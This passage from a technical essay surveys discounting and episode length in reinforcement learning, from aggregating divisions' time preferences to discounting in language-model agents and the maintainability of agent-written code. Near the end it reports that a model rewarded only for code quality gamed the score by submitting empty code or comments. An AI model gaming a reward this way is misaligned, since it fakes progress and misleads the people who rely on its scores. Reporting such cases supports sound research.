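Whether they ought to go back depends on what is fair. Millner and Heal describe twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later the impatient twin has spent most of hers. A planner who returns to equal weights would take savings from the careful twin and give them to the other, which most people would think unjust. Millner and Heal therefore favour shifting weights where the same people share something over time. They also point to data on household spending, which shifting weights often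 explain where a single consistent rate does not.

They reach a different view about a nation that extracts oil over several generations. The people alive at any time decide by weighing their own opinions, and they have no particular reason to keep the weights their grandparents used. A company probably lies somewhere between the two cases. Its divisions persist, but their managers come and go, and each budget round is a chance to weigh everyone's opinions again. A company that works like this should expect to reverse some of its long-term plans.

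### What the agent would have to remember

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. A Markovian reward is one that depends only on the current state and action. Pitis asks whether designers can combine several objectives, each with its own Markovian reward and discount factor, into one objective of the same kind.

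He assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. If two prospects rank equally under every objective, they must also rank equally under the combination. The method must work for any set of objectives, and each objective must have some effect on the combination. Under these assumptions, the objectives can be combined only if they all have the same discount factor.

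The core of the proof is short. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, the assumptions about uncertainty and indifference force the joint value to be a weighted sum of the separate values. Take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only from next year on. Let Δ_S be the difference between their values next year by the sales division's reckoning and Δ_R the difference by research's. With weights w_S and w_R, the joint difference today is

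0.9·w_S·Δ_S + 0.99·w_R·Δ_R.

If the joint objective has its own discount factor γ, the same difference must equal γ(w_S·Δ_S + w_R·Δ_R). If research is indifferent between two plans, Δ_R is zero and γ must be 0.9. If sales is indifferent instead, γ must be 0.99.

Pitis illustrates the problem with ignoring this using an agent that chooses between work and play. Play gives 0.5 each time with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working for ever is worth 3.00 and playing for ever is worth 1.00. Playing once and then working has the highest value, 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It therefore plays for ever, which is the worst of the four plans Pitis compares.

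To fix this, the agent keeps a weight for each objective and multiplies it at each step by that objective's discount factor. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43, or 2.68, so the agent starts work. Millner and Heal derived this rule for groups of people. When every discount factor is constant, the agent only needs to track how many steps have passed, because the weights depend on nothing else.

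If an agent follows this rule forever, the weights set at its starting date govern all its later decisions, which Pitis calls a first-period dictatorship. In the two-division company, sales would have less than 1% of the weight after 50 years, and new directors could not restore its earlier weight without breaking the plan. As a compromise, Pitis suggests mixing the running weights at each step with those the current decision-makers would choose.

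In a numerical test of this compromise, the decision-makers' tastes gradually shifted towards playing once every ten steps. An agent that used only the running weights scored the full 3.20 by the first decision-maker's standards. One that put 90% on the running weights and 10% on the fresh ones scored 3.105, and it later adopted the pattern the newer decision-makers wanted. An agent that used only fresh weights scored 2.635. In this small example, Pitis's compromise lowered the score by the first decision-maker's standards only slightly, but somebody still has to choose the 10%.

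### Discounting without a constant rate

Another approach is to let γ depend on the state and the action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to White (2017) and Pitis (2019). Pitis argued that a fixed discount factor cannot represent every preference that should count as rational. When γ varies, a later reward is multiplied by the discount factors of all the steps before it. Suppose a company uses γ = 0.95 in years when it is short of cash and 0.99 in other years. A profit three years away, with one such year in between, has weight 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.93. Setting γ to 0 at a state ends the episode there, so the same method covers cut-offs.

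Plans remain consistent under this scheme because each discount factor is tied to a situation and does not change as that situation approaches. But the organisation can no longer state its discount rate in advance, and the agent's own actions affect how much the future counts. An agent that expects a loss of 100 next year would count it as 99 in a normal year and 95 in a lean one, which gives it a small reason to run short of cash before the loss arrives.

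State-dependent factors don't resolve the disagreement between the divisions either, since Pitis's 2023 theorem covers them too. They can resolve it if both divisions care about the same profit and differ only in patience. The designers can then add the calendar year to the state and let γ rise from 0.945 in the first year to 0.978 after 20 years, which is again the solution with a clock.

Some governments use a published schedule of rates that decline with delay, an approach associated with the economist Martin Weitzman. Webb, an economist at the University of Manchester, contrasts the constant rates of US public institutions with the declining rates that various European ones have adopted. The last column of the table above is such a schedule for the two-division company. It gives distant profits the weight the directors intend, but restarting it every year produces the reversal described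 earlier. A project that returns 4% and begins in 20 years would be approved today and rejected when its starting date arrives. Tying the schedule to calendar years prevents this but binds later directors to rates that earlier ones set.

Moghimi and colleagues bring general discount functions into reinforcement learning. Their method works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each state at each time, always judged by the weights that applied at the start. This makes the agent resolute, in Skalse and Abate's terms. An earlier attempt at hyperbolic discounting, by Fedus and colleagues in 2019, used one fixed rule for all times. Moghimi and colleagues argue that no such rule can be right when the discount for a further step keeps changing. Their method earned more reward in their tests, which included Atari video games.

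The method needs a clock and an end date known in advance. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the factor for one more step rises from ½ at the start to 10/11 after nine steps. In an endless task it keeps rising towards 1, where value estimates are no longer guaranteed to converge. For such tasks, Moghimi and colleagues therefore use the general discount function up to a planning horizon and a constant γ after it. They prove a bound on the resulting loss, but the distant future, where a declining rate matters most, is still discounted at a constant rate.

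### The case for one cost of capital

A finance director might reply that companies settled this long ago by valuing every project at their cost of capital, whatever each division prefers. If that rate is the 3.8% a year that Alibaba's figures implied, 10.4 in a year is worth 10.02 now, so the company waits, whether the choice is immediate or 20 years away.

For money, this is a strong reply. Strotz distinguishes a market interest rate from a person's own discount rate. People who can borrow and lend freely adjust their spending until they value an extra 100 now and an extra 103.8 in a year equally. Impatient people spend more now, which leaves them with less later and makes extra money more valuable to them then. Patient and impatient people therefore agree on what a small project is worth, and differ only in when they spend the proceeds. The company can choose whatever is worth most at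 3.8% and let each division spend its share at its own pace, as the twins could with their inheritance.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem still applies, so using an outside rate must sometimes mean going against a unanimous group. Consider a project that brings in 892 now, costs 1,890 next year and brings in 1,000 the year after. Sales and research each value it at about +1, but at 3.8% it is worth −0.7. Such cases require cash flows that change sign more than once, as with a mine that costs money to open, earns money and then costs money to close. If all of a project's costs come before its earnings and both divisions favour it, it will also be worth doing at any rate between theirs. And if the divisions can borrow and lend at 3.8%, rejecting the example project is right, because they could instead borrow 892 from a bank now, pay the bank 1,890 next year and receive slightly more than 1,000 the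 year after.

The reply is weaker when an organisation can't borrow. A division with a fixed annual budget can't move money between years at 3.8%, so its own impatience affects what it wants the agent to do. A company that sets its hurdle rate (the minimum yearly return it demands from a project) above its cost of capital is also basing its discount rate on something besides the market.

Many of an agent's results, such as customers' trust, employees' skills or the safety of a plant, are not money. If sales and research disagree only about what a lost customer is worth on the day he leaves, a single γ is enough, because Pitis's obstacle disappears when the discount factors are equal and an ordinary weighted reward can express the compromise. If they disagree about how much less it matters to lose the customer in ten years than today, and no market price settles the question, the agent must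 also keep track of time.

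## Experiments that vary the discount factor

Agents that learn with a lower discount factor γ often earn more reward in the long run than agents that learn with a higher one, which counts against reading γ as a time preference. For example, a company with a discount rate of 10% a year might use an agent to make weekly decisions. The matching γ is 0.9982, but if the agent has only a few months of data to learn from, setting γ to 0.99 may well produce a better policy, even when judged at the company's 10% rate. One interpretation is that γ is a setting for learning, much like the learning rate, so its conversion into a yearly interest rate is irrelevant.

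### Planning on a faulty model

Jiang and colleagues gave the objection a precise form in 2015. They considered an agent that estimates a model of its environment (the probability with which each action leads from one state to another) and then works out the best policy for that model. The organisation judges the result with a discount factor γ_eval, while the agent plans with a lower one, γ. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy falls short of the best one by no more than

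R_max·(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)).

R_max is the largest possible reward, and no reward is negative. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of effective horizons. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's horizon and H_eval the organisation's, set R_max to 1, and write ε for the square root. The limit on the loss is then

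(H_eval − H) + 2H²ε.

The part in brackets is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, which is at most one unit of reward for each step given up. The rest is the loss from planning with a poorly estimated model. It grows with the square of the horizon because the model can be wrong at each of about H steps, and each error can distort the value of up to H steps of later reward.

A longer horizon reduces one loss and increases the other, so the total is lowest at an intermediate horizon. If we treat ε as fixed, this is H = 1/(4ε). Since ε is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon, until it reaches H_eval. The table shows this for γ_eval = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

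| Planning γ | Loss from the shorter horizon | Loss from the faulty model | Total | Total with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 91 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 81 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

These worst-case figures are very loose. No policy can earn more than 100 here, so a guarantee of losing at most 87.5 tells us little. For random problems with ten states, Arumugam and colleagues calculate that the limit is lowest at the full γ of 0.99 only when n exceeds about 900,000. The theorem still explains why an intermediate γ can be best and why the best γ rises with more data.

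Raising γ also increases |Π|, the number of policies that could be optimal, which makes it more likely that one of them looks good only because of errors in the model. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward everywhere can be optimal. Arumugam and colleagues estimated |Π| for their random problems and found that it grew gradually with γ, reaching about 20 of the 1,024 possible policies at γ = 0.99.

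In experiments, a lower γ helps when the agent has far less data than the formula covers. Arumugam and colleagues repeated a test by Jiang and colleagues on randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states and gave a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent saw 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each, estimated the probabilities from them, and planned with eleven values of γ between 0 and 0.99. The researchers then scored each plan in the true problem at γ = 0.99, using 1,000 datasets for each number of runs. Intermediate values of γ gave the smallest losses, and the best value rose with the number of runs. With five runs, the agent had on average only two or three observations of each action in each state, so a long plan depended mostly on unreliable estimates.

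Arumugam and colleagues then produced near-mirror images of these curves by another method. They kept γ at 0.99 and had the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random, which rules out plans that depend on getting every step right. A lower γ therefore helped because it was one of several ways to stop the agent from relying too much on its model, not because impatience itself was useful.

In later work, the case for a low γ weakens as an agent gains experience. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied an agent that meets a series of related tasks and uses the earlier ones to improve its model of the next. As its starting model improved, the best γ rose and the loss shrank. They suggest raising γ slowly as tasks accumulate. If a company fixes γ when it launches an agent and then collects data for two years, its original setting may no longer be right.

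### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation stops a learning program from fitting chance patterns in its data, usually by penalising extreme estimates. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for some common algorithms, lowering γ is exactly equivalent to adding such a penalty.

Their main example is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value V(s) of a state after each step. If the agent receives reward r and moves to state s′, the adjustment is proportional to

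r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Multiplying this by γ_eval/γ and rearranging gives

(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)·V(s).

This is the adjustment that an agent with the organisation's own γ_eval would make, except for the scale of the rewards and a matching change in the learning rate, plus a last term that pulls every estimate towards zero. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the pull is a tenth of the estimate. Adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the learning objective, with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ), would produce the same pull.

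Pulling value estimates towards zero helps when high estimates are mostly noise, but adds error when they are accurate. Amit and colleagues tested when it helps on 1,000 random problems on a four-by-four grid. The agent estimated the values of states under a fixed policy, and the researchers compared its estimates with the true values at γ = 0.99. A lower γ clearly improved the estimates when data were scarce.

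It also helped more when the data covered all states evenly. The penalty acts on a state each time the state appears in the data, so it barely changes the estimates for rare states, which may need it most. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid, because a short record then represents the whole grid poorly. Business data is often poorly suited to this remedy because it covers thousands of ordinary weeks and only a handful of crises.

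As with random actions, there was a substitute for lowering γ. A standard penalty on the size of the estimates brought similar gains in the grid problems with γ left at 0.99.

### Neural networks and long episodes

Most modern agents do not plan with an explicit model. A common design has two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Engineers usually train the critic with a γ below 1 but report the undiscounted total reward.

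Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, examined this practice on simulated robots, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves the actor in small steps, and trained the critic with γ set to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. The goal was to maximise the undiscounted total reward, so the theoretically correct setting was γ = 1. The best setting was always below 1, and setting γ to 1 usually reduced performance.

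Noise in distant rewards is part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found a second cause by giving the critic extra samples at each state, which should reduce noise. This had roughly the effect they expected at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it made performance markedly worse in four of six tasks, which suggests that the critic predicted poorly for states it had not trained on. Long-run values seem to be harder for a network to represent, regardless of noise.

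Even in theory, the γ in such software is not quite a time preference. An agent that maximises the discounted sum from the start of an episode should give less weight to improving its late decisions than its early ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that most software omits this weighting, so it evaluates each decision over a short horizon but treats all decisions as equally important. Nota and Thomas proved in 2020 that these updates do not in general follow the gradient of any fixed objective. An annual equivalent rate is still useful for describing how the critic values a delay, but there may be no single discounted sum that the agent as a whole maximises.

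Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, note that the usual γ of 0.99 gives simulated robots an effective horizon of 100 steps, although their evaluation lasts 1,000. Simply using 0.999 "rarely works well in practice", so they propose keeping the low γ and correcting its estimates. The value of a state at the higher discount factor γ′ equals its value at γ plus a series of corrections, which can be calculated from the low-γ values of later states. Each correction multiplies the largest possible remaining error by (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ). This factor is 0.9 when γ is 0.99 and γ′ is 0.999, so guaranteeing a 90% cut in the error would take 22 corrections. Each correction also adds noise, and in a small test the error fell at first and then crept up again. The method still improved results on standard tasks.

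### A low γ that wins and is still short-sighted

A low γ can be the best available training setting and still make the agent short-sighted, as the routing problems in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) show. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot had to visit 15 zones within 2,000 steps. One only required it to be quick, while the other gave each zone its own deadline and ended the episode if the robot missed one. In a third task, the robot had to turn six zones the same colour. The goal in all three tasks was to maximise total undiscounted reward, but at γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its weight.

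Li and colleagues trained ordinary PPO with γ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Lower values gave better final results on all three tasks by the undiscounted measure, most clearly in the version with deadlines. So far, the experiment supports the objection.

They then modified PPO so that the critic estimates the uncertainty of the total reward as well as its average, and learns more cautiously where the uncertainty is large. With this change, training at γ = 1 roughly matched ordinary PPO at 0.99 on two tasks and beat it on the one with deadlines. A third method used one network to pick the next zone and another to steer towards it, and the zone-picking network was also trained without discounting. The table gives average scores for the task with deadlines.

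| Training method | Undiscounted score | Score discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, γ = 0.99 | 14.15 | 1.12 |
| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 16.19 | 0.67 |
| Zone-by-zone method, γ = 1 | 21.95 | 0.91 |

Ordinary PPO scored highest of the three on the discounted sum but lowest on the real task. Its behaviour in one difficult layout, where two zones were about to expire, fits that result. The γ = 0.99 agent always went to the nearest zone first and in most runs soon failed, while the modified agent went straight to the two urgent zones. The low γ had made up for a weakness in the algorithm, but it had also taught the agent to favour nearby zones. Once the researchers had dealt with the weakness, the low γ only harmed performance.

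Part of the zone-by-zone method's lead comes from its designers' knowledge of the task, so its margin overstates how much discounting hurts performance. On the colour task it outperformed ordinary PPO on both measures, so discounting alone cannot explain ordinary PPO's trouble there. Discounting also had an advantage, because ordinary PPO at 0.99 generally needed less experience to learn.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, also found mixed results. Their agent adjusts a search program while it runs, choosing how many candidate solutions the program tries at each step. The program has to find a hidden string of n bits, and the score is its expected running time divided by n, so lower is better. At n = 100, a good run takes about 150 steps, which is longer than the 100-step horizon of γ = 0.99.

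Raising γ from 0.99 to 1 helped a lot with a double deep Q-network, a learning method that estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest estimate. At n = 100, the best policy's score fell from 6.44 to 5.50, against an ideal of 5.31. At n = 300, it fell from 8.62 to 6.03, against an ideal of 5.75.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers subtracted a constant b from every reward, which makes the agent explore more. With that change, γ = 0.99 was best at all four problem sizes from 50 to 300, and at n = 300 it scored 5.99, slightly better than any agent without the change. One likely reason is that the subtraction lowers every long-run value by b/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

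Nguyen and colleagues report that a higher γ did not improve PPO. Their figures are slightly more favourable, since with rescaled rewards the best policy at γ = 1 beat the best at 0.99 for three of the four problem sizes, but most of these policies were still poor. They also tried the modified PPO of Li and colleagues, which had worked for routing robots, but it did not help, so it is evidently not a general fix.

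### The length tax on language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, it calls a tool, such as a calendar or a payment service, and reads the result. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how discounting affects such agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. A typical task is to move the wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. At the end, software checks whether each part of the task is complete.

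ProCredit is a training method that runs these checks after every turn. The model attempts each task eight times, with up to 50 turns per attempt. A turn earns a reward if it increases the share of checks that pass, and loses reward if it undoes progress. A successful attempt earns an extra reward of 1 at the end. Each turn then gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, and training makes actions with more credit more likely. With a discount factor of γ = 1, a turn gets full credit for all later progress, while with γ = 0.95 it gets less credit the longer that progress takes.

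Ma and colleagues call the effect a length tax. Suppose an attempt includes one extra turn that changes nothing, such as a look at the alarm list. Every later reward is delayed by one turn and multiplied by another factor of γ. If those rewards contributed D to an earlier turn's return, they now contribute γD, a loss of (1 − γ)D. At γ = 0.95 the loss is 5% of D, whether the extra turn is useless or prevents an error. Discounted to the opening turn, the final reward of 1 is worth 0.70 in an eight-turn success and 0.46 in a sixteen-turn success.

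The researchers checked this on real training attempts at tasks where every attempt had succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the figure fell to 5% to 16%.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of language models, on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5% of the test tasks after training with γ = 1 and 68.5% with γ = 0.95. The corresponding figures were 78.2% and 68.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model, and 78.7% and 65.1% for the 35-billion-parameter model. Each figure is an average of three training runs. The gap for the smallest model is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, but the gaps for the other two are much larger. Another method, GiGPO, using the same progress rewards, also did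 better without discounting on the two larger models, by 6 and 17 points.

Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty for the two smaller models.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
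| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Discounting shortened attempts at every level of difficulty, and the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded half as often on hard tasks. The larger model's success rate on easy tasks fell 6.6 points, so Ma and colleagues' statement that success on these tasks hardly changed is true only of the smaller model.

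In another test, which helps isolate the cause, they applied γ = 0.95 only to tasks where every attempt had succeeded, so discounting could do little except reward shorter successes. The 9-billion model then completed 73.6% of the test tasks, about halfway between the two main results, while the 4-billion model's completion rate did not fall.

This is the clearest current evidence against a low γ, but the researchers compared only 0.95 and 1. A γ of 0.95 is severe here because it gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, and hard tasks take more than 30. A γ of 0.99 might have done little damage. In the robot experiments, the main reasons for discounting were that reward totals were noisy and a network struggled to predict them. Those reasons are weaker or absent for ProCredit, which has no critic and works out credit from verified progress in attempts of limited length.

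An organisation may have good reason to want fewer turns, since each one uses time and computing power. In that case, the designers can subtract an amount from the reward that reflects what each turn actually uses. A discount factor instead reduces the remaining reward by a percentage each turn, so the penalty for an extra check is largest when the most reward is at stake.

### Judging the trained policy

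In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether a low γ had helped because they scored the finished policy by a separate measure. An organisation can do the same, as Alibaba's researchers did with their ordering policies, by training agents with several discount factors and scoring them all on its own criterion, with its own discount rate and over the period it cares about. If the agent with γ = 0.95 scores best, the low setting helped it learn and did no harm. A low setting may also do no harm because the low and higher values of γ lie on the same side of the point at which the best decision changes.

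The length of a test matters as much as the discount rate. The machine that costs 100 and earns 1 a week is a good purchase at a discount rate of 10% a year, but an agent that refuses it would score higher in a 52-week test. At that rate, the machine takes about 111 weeks to cover its price, so any shorter test gives the wrong result unless the evaluators add a terminal value for the machine.

An average score can also hide poor performance on long tasks. If nine in ten of a company's tasks were easy, the smaller ProCredit model would have scored almost the same at either discount factor, with the losses concentrated in the few long tasks, so it is worth scoring tasks with late consequences separately.

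A result that favours the low γ also applies only to the algorithm and data used in the experiment. A company that had tested only ordinary PPO on the routing task would have chosen γ = 0.99 and ended up with a robot that drove past expiring zones. It would have had to try a better algorithm at γ = 1 to find out how much performance it was losing.

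## Experiments that vary the episode length

An agent can ignore everything after its last step without harm if the task ends there, but not if only the training run ends there. When a simulated robot is learning to walk, its designers may stop it after 1,000 steps just so they can restart it from another position and vary its experience. In use the robot would keep walking, so it shouldn't learn to move in a way that makes it fall on step 1,001.

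In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) tested what agents learn under both kinds of ending. Most of their experiments used PPO, the algorithm from the robot experiments above. The standard version treated every time limit as a real ending, with no reward after it, and did not tell the agent how much time was left.

### Telling the agent how much time is left

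The simplest task with a real ending has two states. The agent can wait at A for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1, but it can never leave B, and every further step there gives −1. In a ten-step episode, jumping at once gives a total of −8, while jumping on the last step gives 1. An agent without a clock can't tell the last step from the others, so its best policy is never to jump.

Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the agent's input as a single number. In one test, the agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns a reward only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash. An agent given the remaining time learned to take more risks as time ran short. Without that input, the agent settled on a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each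 position, which varied between training runs.

The clock also improved results on several of 19 standard robot-control tasks, most of them 1,000 steps long. At γ = 0.99, agents without a clock often kept pace at first and then stopped improving. As they got better, they survived until the time limit more often, so the same position sometimes led to much more reward and sometimes to none. At γ = 1 this difference was larger, and their performance often collapsed. This may be another reason why γ = 1 did badly in some of the experiments on discount factors.

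The most striking change in behaviour was in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which is a good strategy only if the task ends there. Pardo and colleagues call this dive a "photo finish".

### Carrying value across a cut-off

For artificial endings, Pardo and colleagues use bootstrapping at the cut-off, which means adding the agent's own estimate, V, of the value of the state it has reached. After a reward r and a move to state s′ at the time limit, a standard agent updates its estimate towards r alone, while a bootstrapping agent updates it towards r + γV(s′), as on any other step. V(s′) serves as a terminal value that the agent learns from experience instead of receiving from its designers.

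A small grid shows the difference. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner, and it loses 1 for each move. It starts in a random cell and has three steps.

| Agent | Value after the time limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no clock | Zero | Goes to the nearest goal, even if it can't arrive in time |
| With a clock | Zero | Goes to the nearest goal if it can arrive in time, otherwise stays put |
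| Bootstrapping, no clock | The agent's own estimate | Goes to the goal that pays 50 |

The standard agent's policy is wrong for both versions of the task. In this grid, a third of its updates fall on the time limit, so it effectively multiplies the value of the next cell by two thirds as well as by γ. A time limit that the agent can't see therefore acts as extra discounting.

The same arithmetic applies to the business with the machine. Suppose the business owns the machine throughout every 52-week episode, and the designers have set γ to 0.99817 to match a discount rate of 10% a year. No income follows one week in 52, so the agent multiplies later income by a further 51/52 for each week of delay. It values the machine's future income at about 47 instead of 545, equivalent to a discount rate of about 200% a year. Nobody chose that rate, and it doesn't appear in the settings file. The rate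 also varies with the agent's behaviour, because a state that the agent visits only early in an episode never falls in the last week.

With bootstrapping, Hopper trained in episodes of 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time, and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. The training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the bootstrapping agent did far better than the standard one.

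These tasks suit the method because hopping looks much the same on step 250 as on step 50, so a short episode contains nearly everything the agent needs to learn. But if a machine needs a costly overhaul in its third year and every 52-week episode starts with a new machine, no overhaul ever appears in the data, and the bootstrapped estimate omits its cost. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states so that agents explore enough, which here would mean starting some episodes with an old machine.

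### Language models trained without a discount

Much of the current training of language models does not discount later rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor, γ, to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that the episodes are short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). Often the only reward comes at the end. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports that for agents that write software, this reward commonly depends only on whether the submitted code passes the tests.

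With γ = 1 and a single final reward, a success after fifty turns earns the same reward as one after five, and a fault discovered the following week doesn't reduce that reward. To penalise such faults, the designers would have to change when the grading happens or what it covers, because γ is already at its maximum.

Researchers who do lower γ in this setting mostly want shorter answers. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lower γ shortened a small model's answers to school mathematics problems but could also make them less accurate. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with a lower γ on its reward for correct answers switched approach more often and quickly gave up on approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. This is a kind of impatience, but the delay is measured in tokens, so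 it concerns how long the model works on a problem, not what happens to the result next month.

Most software projects continue after the tests cut off the episode, and someone will change the same code again, so bootstrapping in Pardo and colleagues' sense would need an estimate of how easy the code will be to work on. *Groupwise Agentic Grading* comes closer to this by ranking solutions to the same task and shifting credit from the worse-made ones to the better-made. But models can exploit quality scores. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a project in which rewarding quality alone led a model to submit empty code or comments, which scored very well. The reviewers found no well-documented study that used a model of maintainability as the reward and then checked the resulting code with independent measures.

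### How agent-written code holds up

If training teaches agents to pass the current tests and ignore what happens later, their code should be harder to build on than code by people who expected to maintain it. Attempts at the same later task should then fail more often when they start from an agent's code.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The same agent attempted each second and third change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own, with the same instructions and hidden tests. Five coding systems, each running on two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

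Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, both versions started from identical code and the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs does not explain the later losses. The gap was 14.0 points under the stricter standard used in the table, which also required the code to pass the tests for all earlier changes.

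| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Almost all the damage came from code that was already broken. Part of the gap in the middle row is due to the standard itself, which counts an agent as failing if it inherits a failure and leaves it alone. But agents that inherited failures also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often. One agent wrote faulty logic for the first change and then reused it in the second, which it had solved without trouble when it started from the developers' code.

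When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. Pan and colleagues also removed the few cases where the agent's earlier work had already solved the next task, or where they could not check this. The remaining data rule out a disadvantage of more than about half a point.

No system completed more than 53% of the first changes, which is hard to explain by training horizons. An agent that had learned to optimise only for the current test should pass it and leave problems for later changes. Training already penalises failing the current test, whatever the episode length.

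Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, report results closer to the predicted pattern. They deleted the contents of working functions, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. The same agent then attempted a further task on both the rewritten version and the original human one. Success was lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four sets of tasks, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the model GLM 4.7. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the losses. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained them better.

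So working agent code carried a penalty in one study but not the other. Patel and colleagues made the agent rewrite the functions that the next task concerned, which may expose differences that Pan and colleagues missed because the tasks in their sequences were often less closely related. But Patel and colleagues ran each case only once and had no comparison like Pan and colleagues' first change to show how much results vary by chance. In both studies, the later tasks came from projects that had developed around the human code, which may have favoured that code.

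The structure of agents' code gets worse over longer sequences of changes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models build 36 programs from scratch and extend them in three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. Each stage specified only what the program should do. One program searches source code, first in Python alone and later in several other languages, so an agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it. The best model passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

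Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects over their histories. The comparison is loose because a stage that adds a whole feature is a different unit from a change in a project's history. Telling agents to avoid bloated code lowered erosion from the start but usually didn't stop it from rising. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and the share of stages it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

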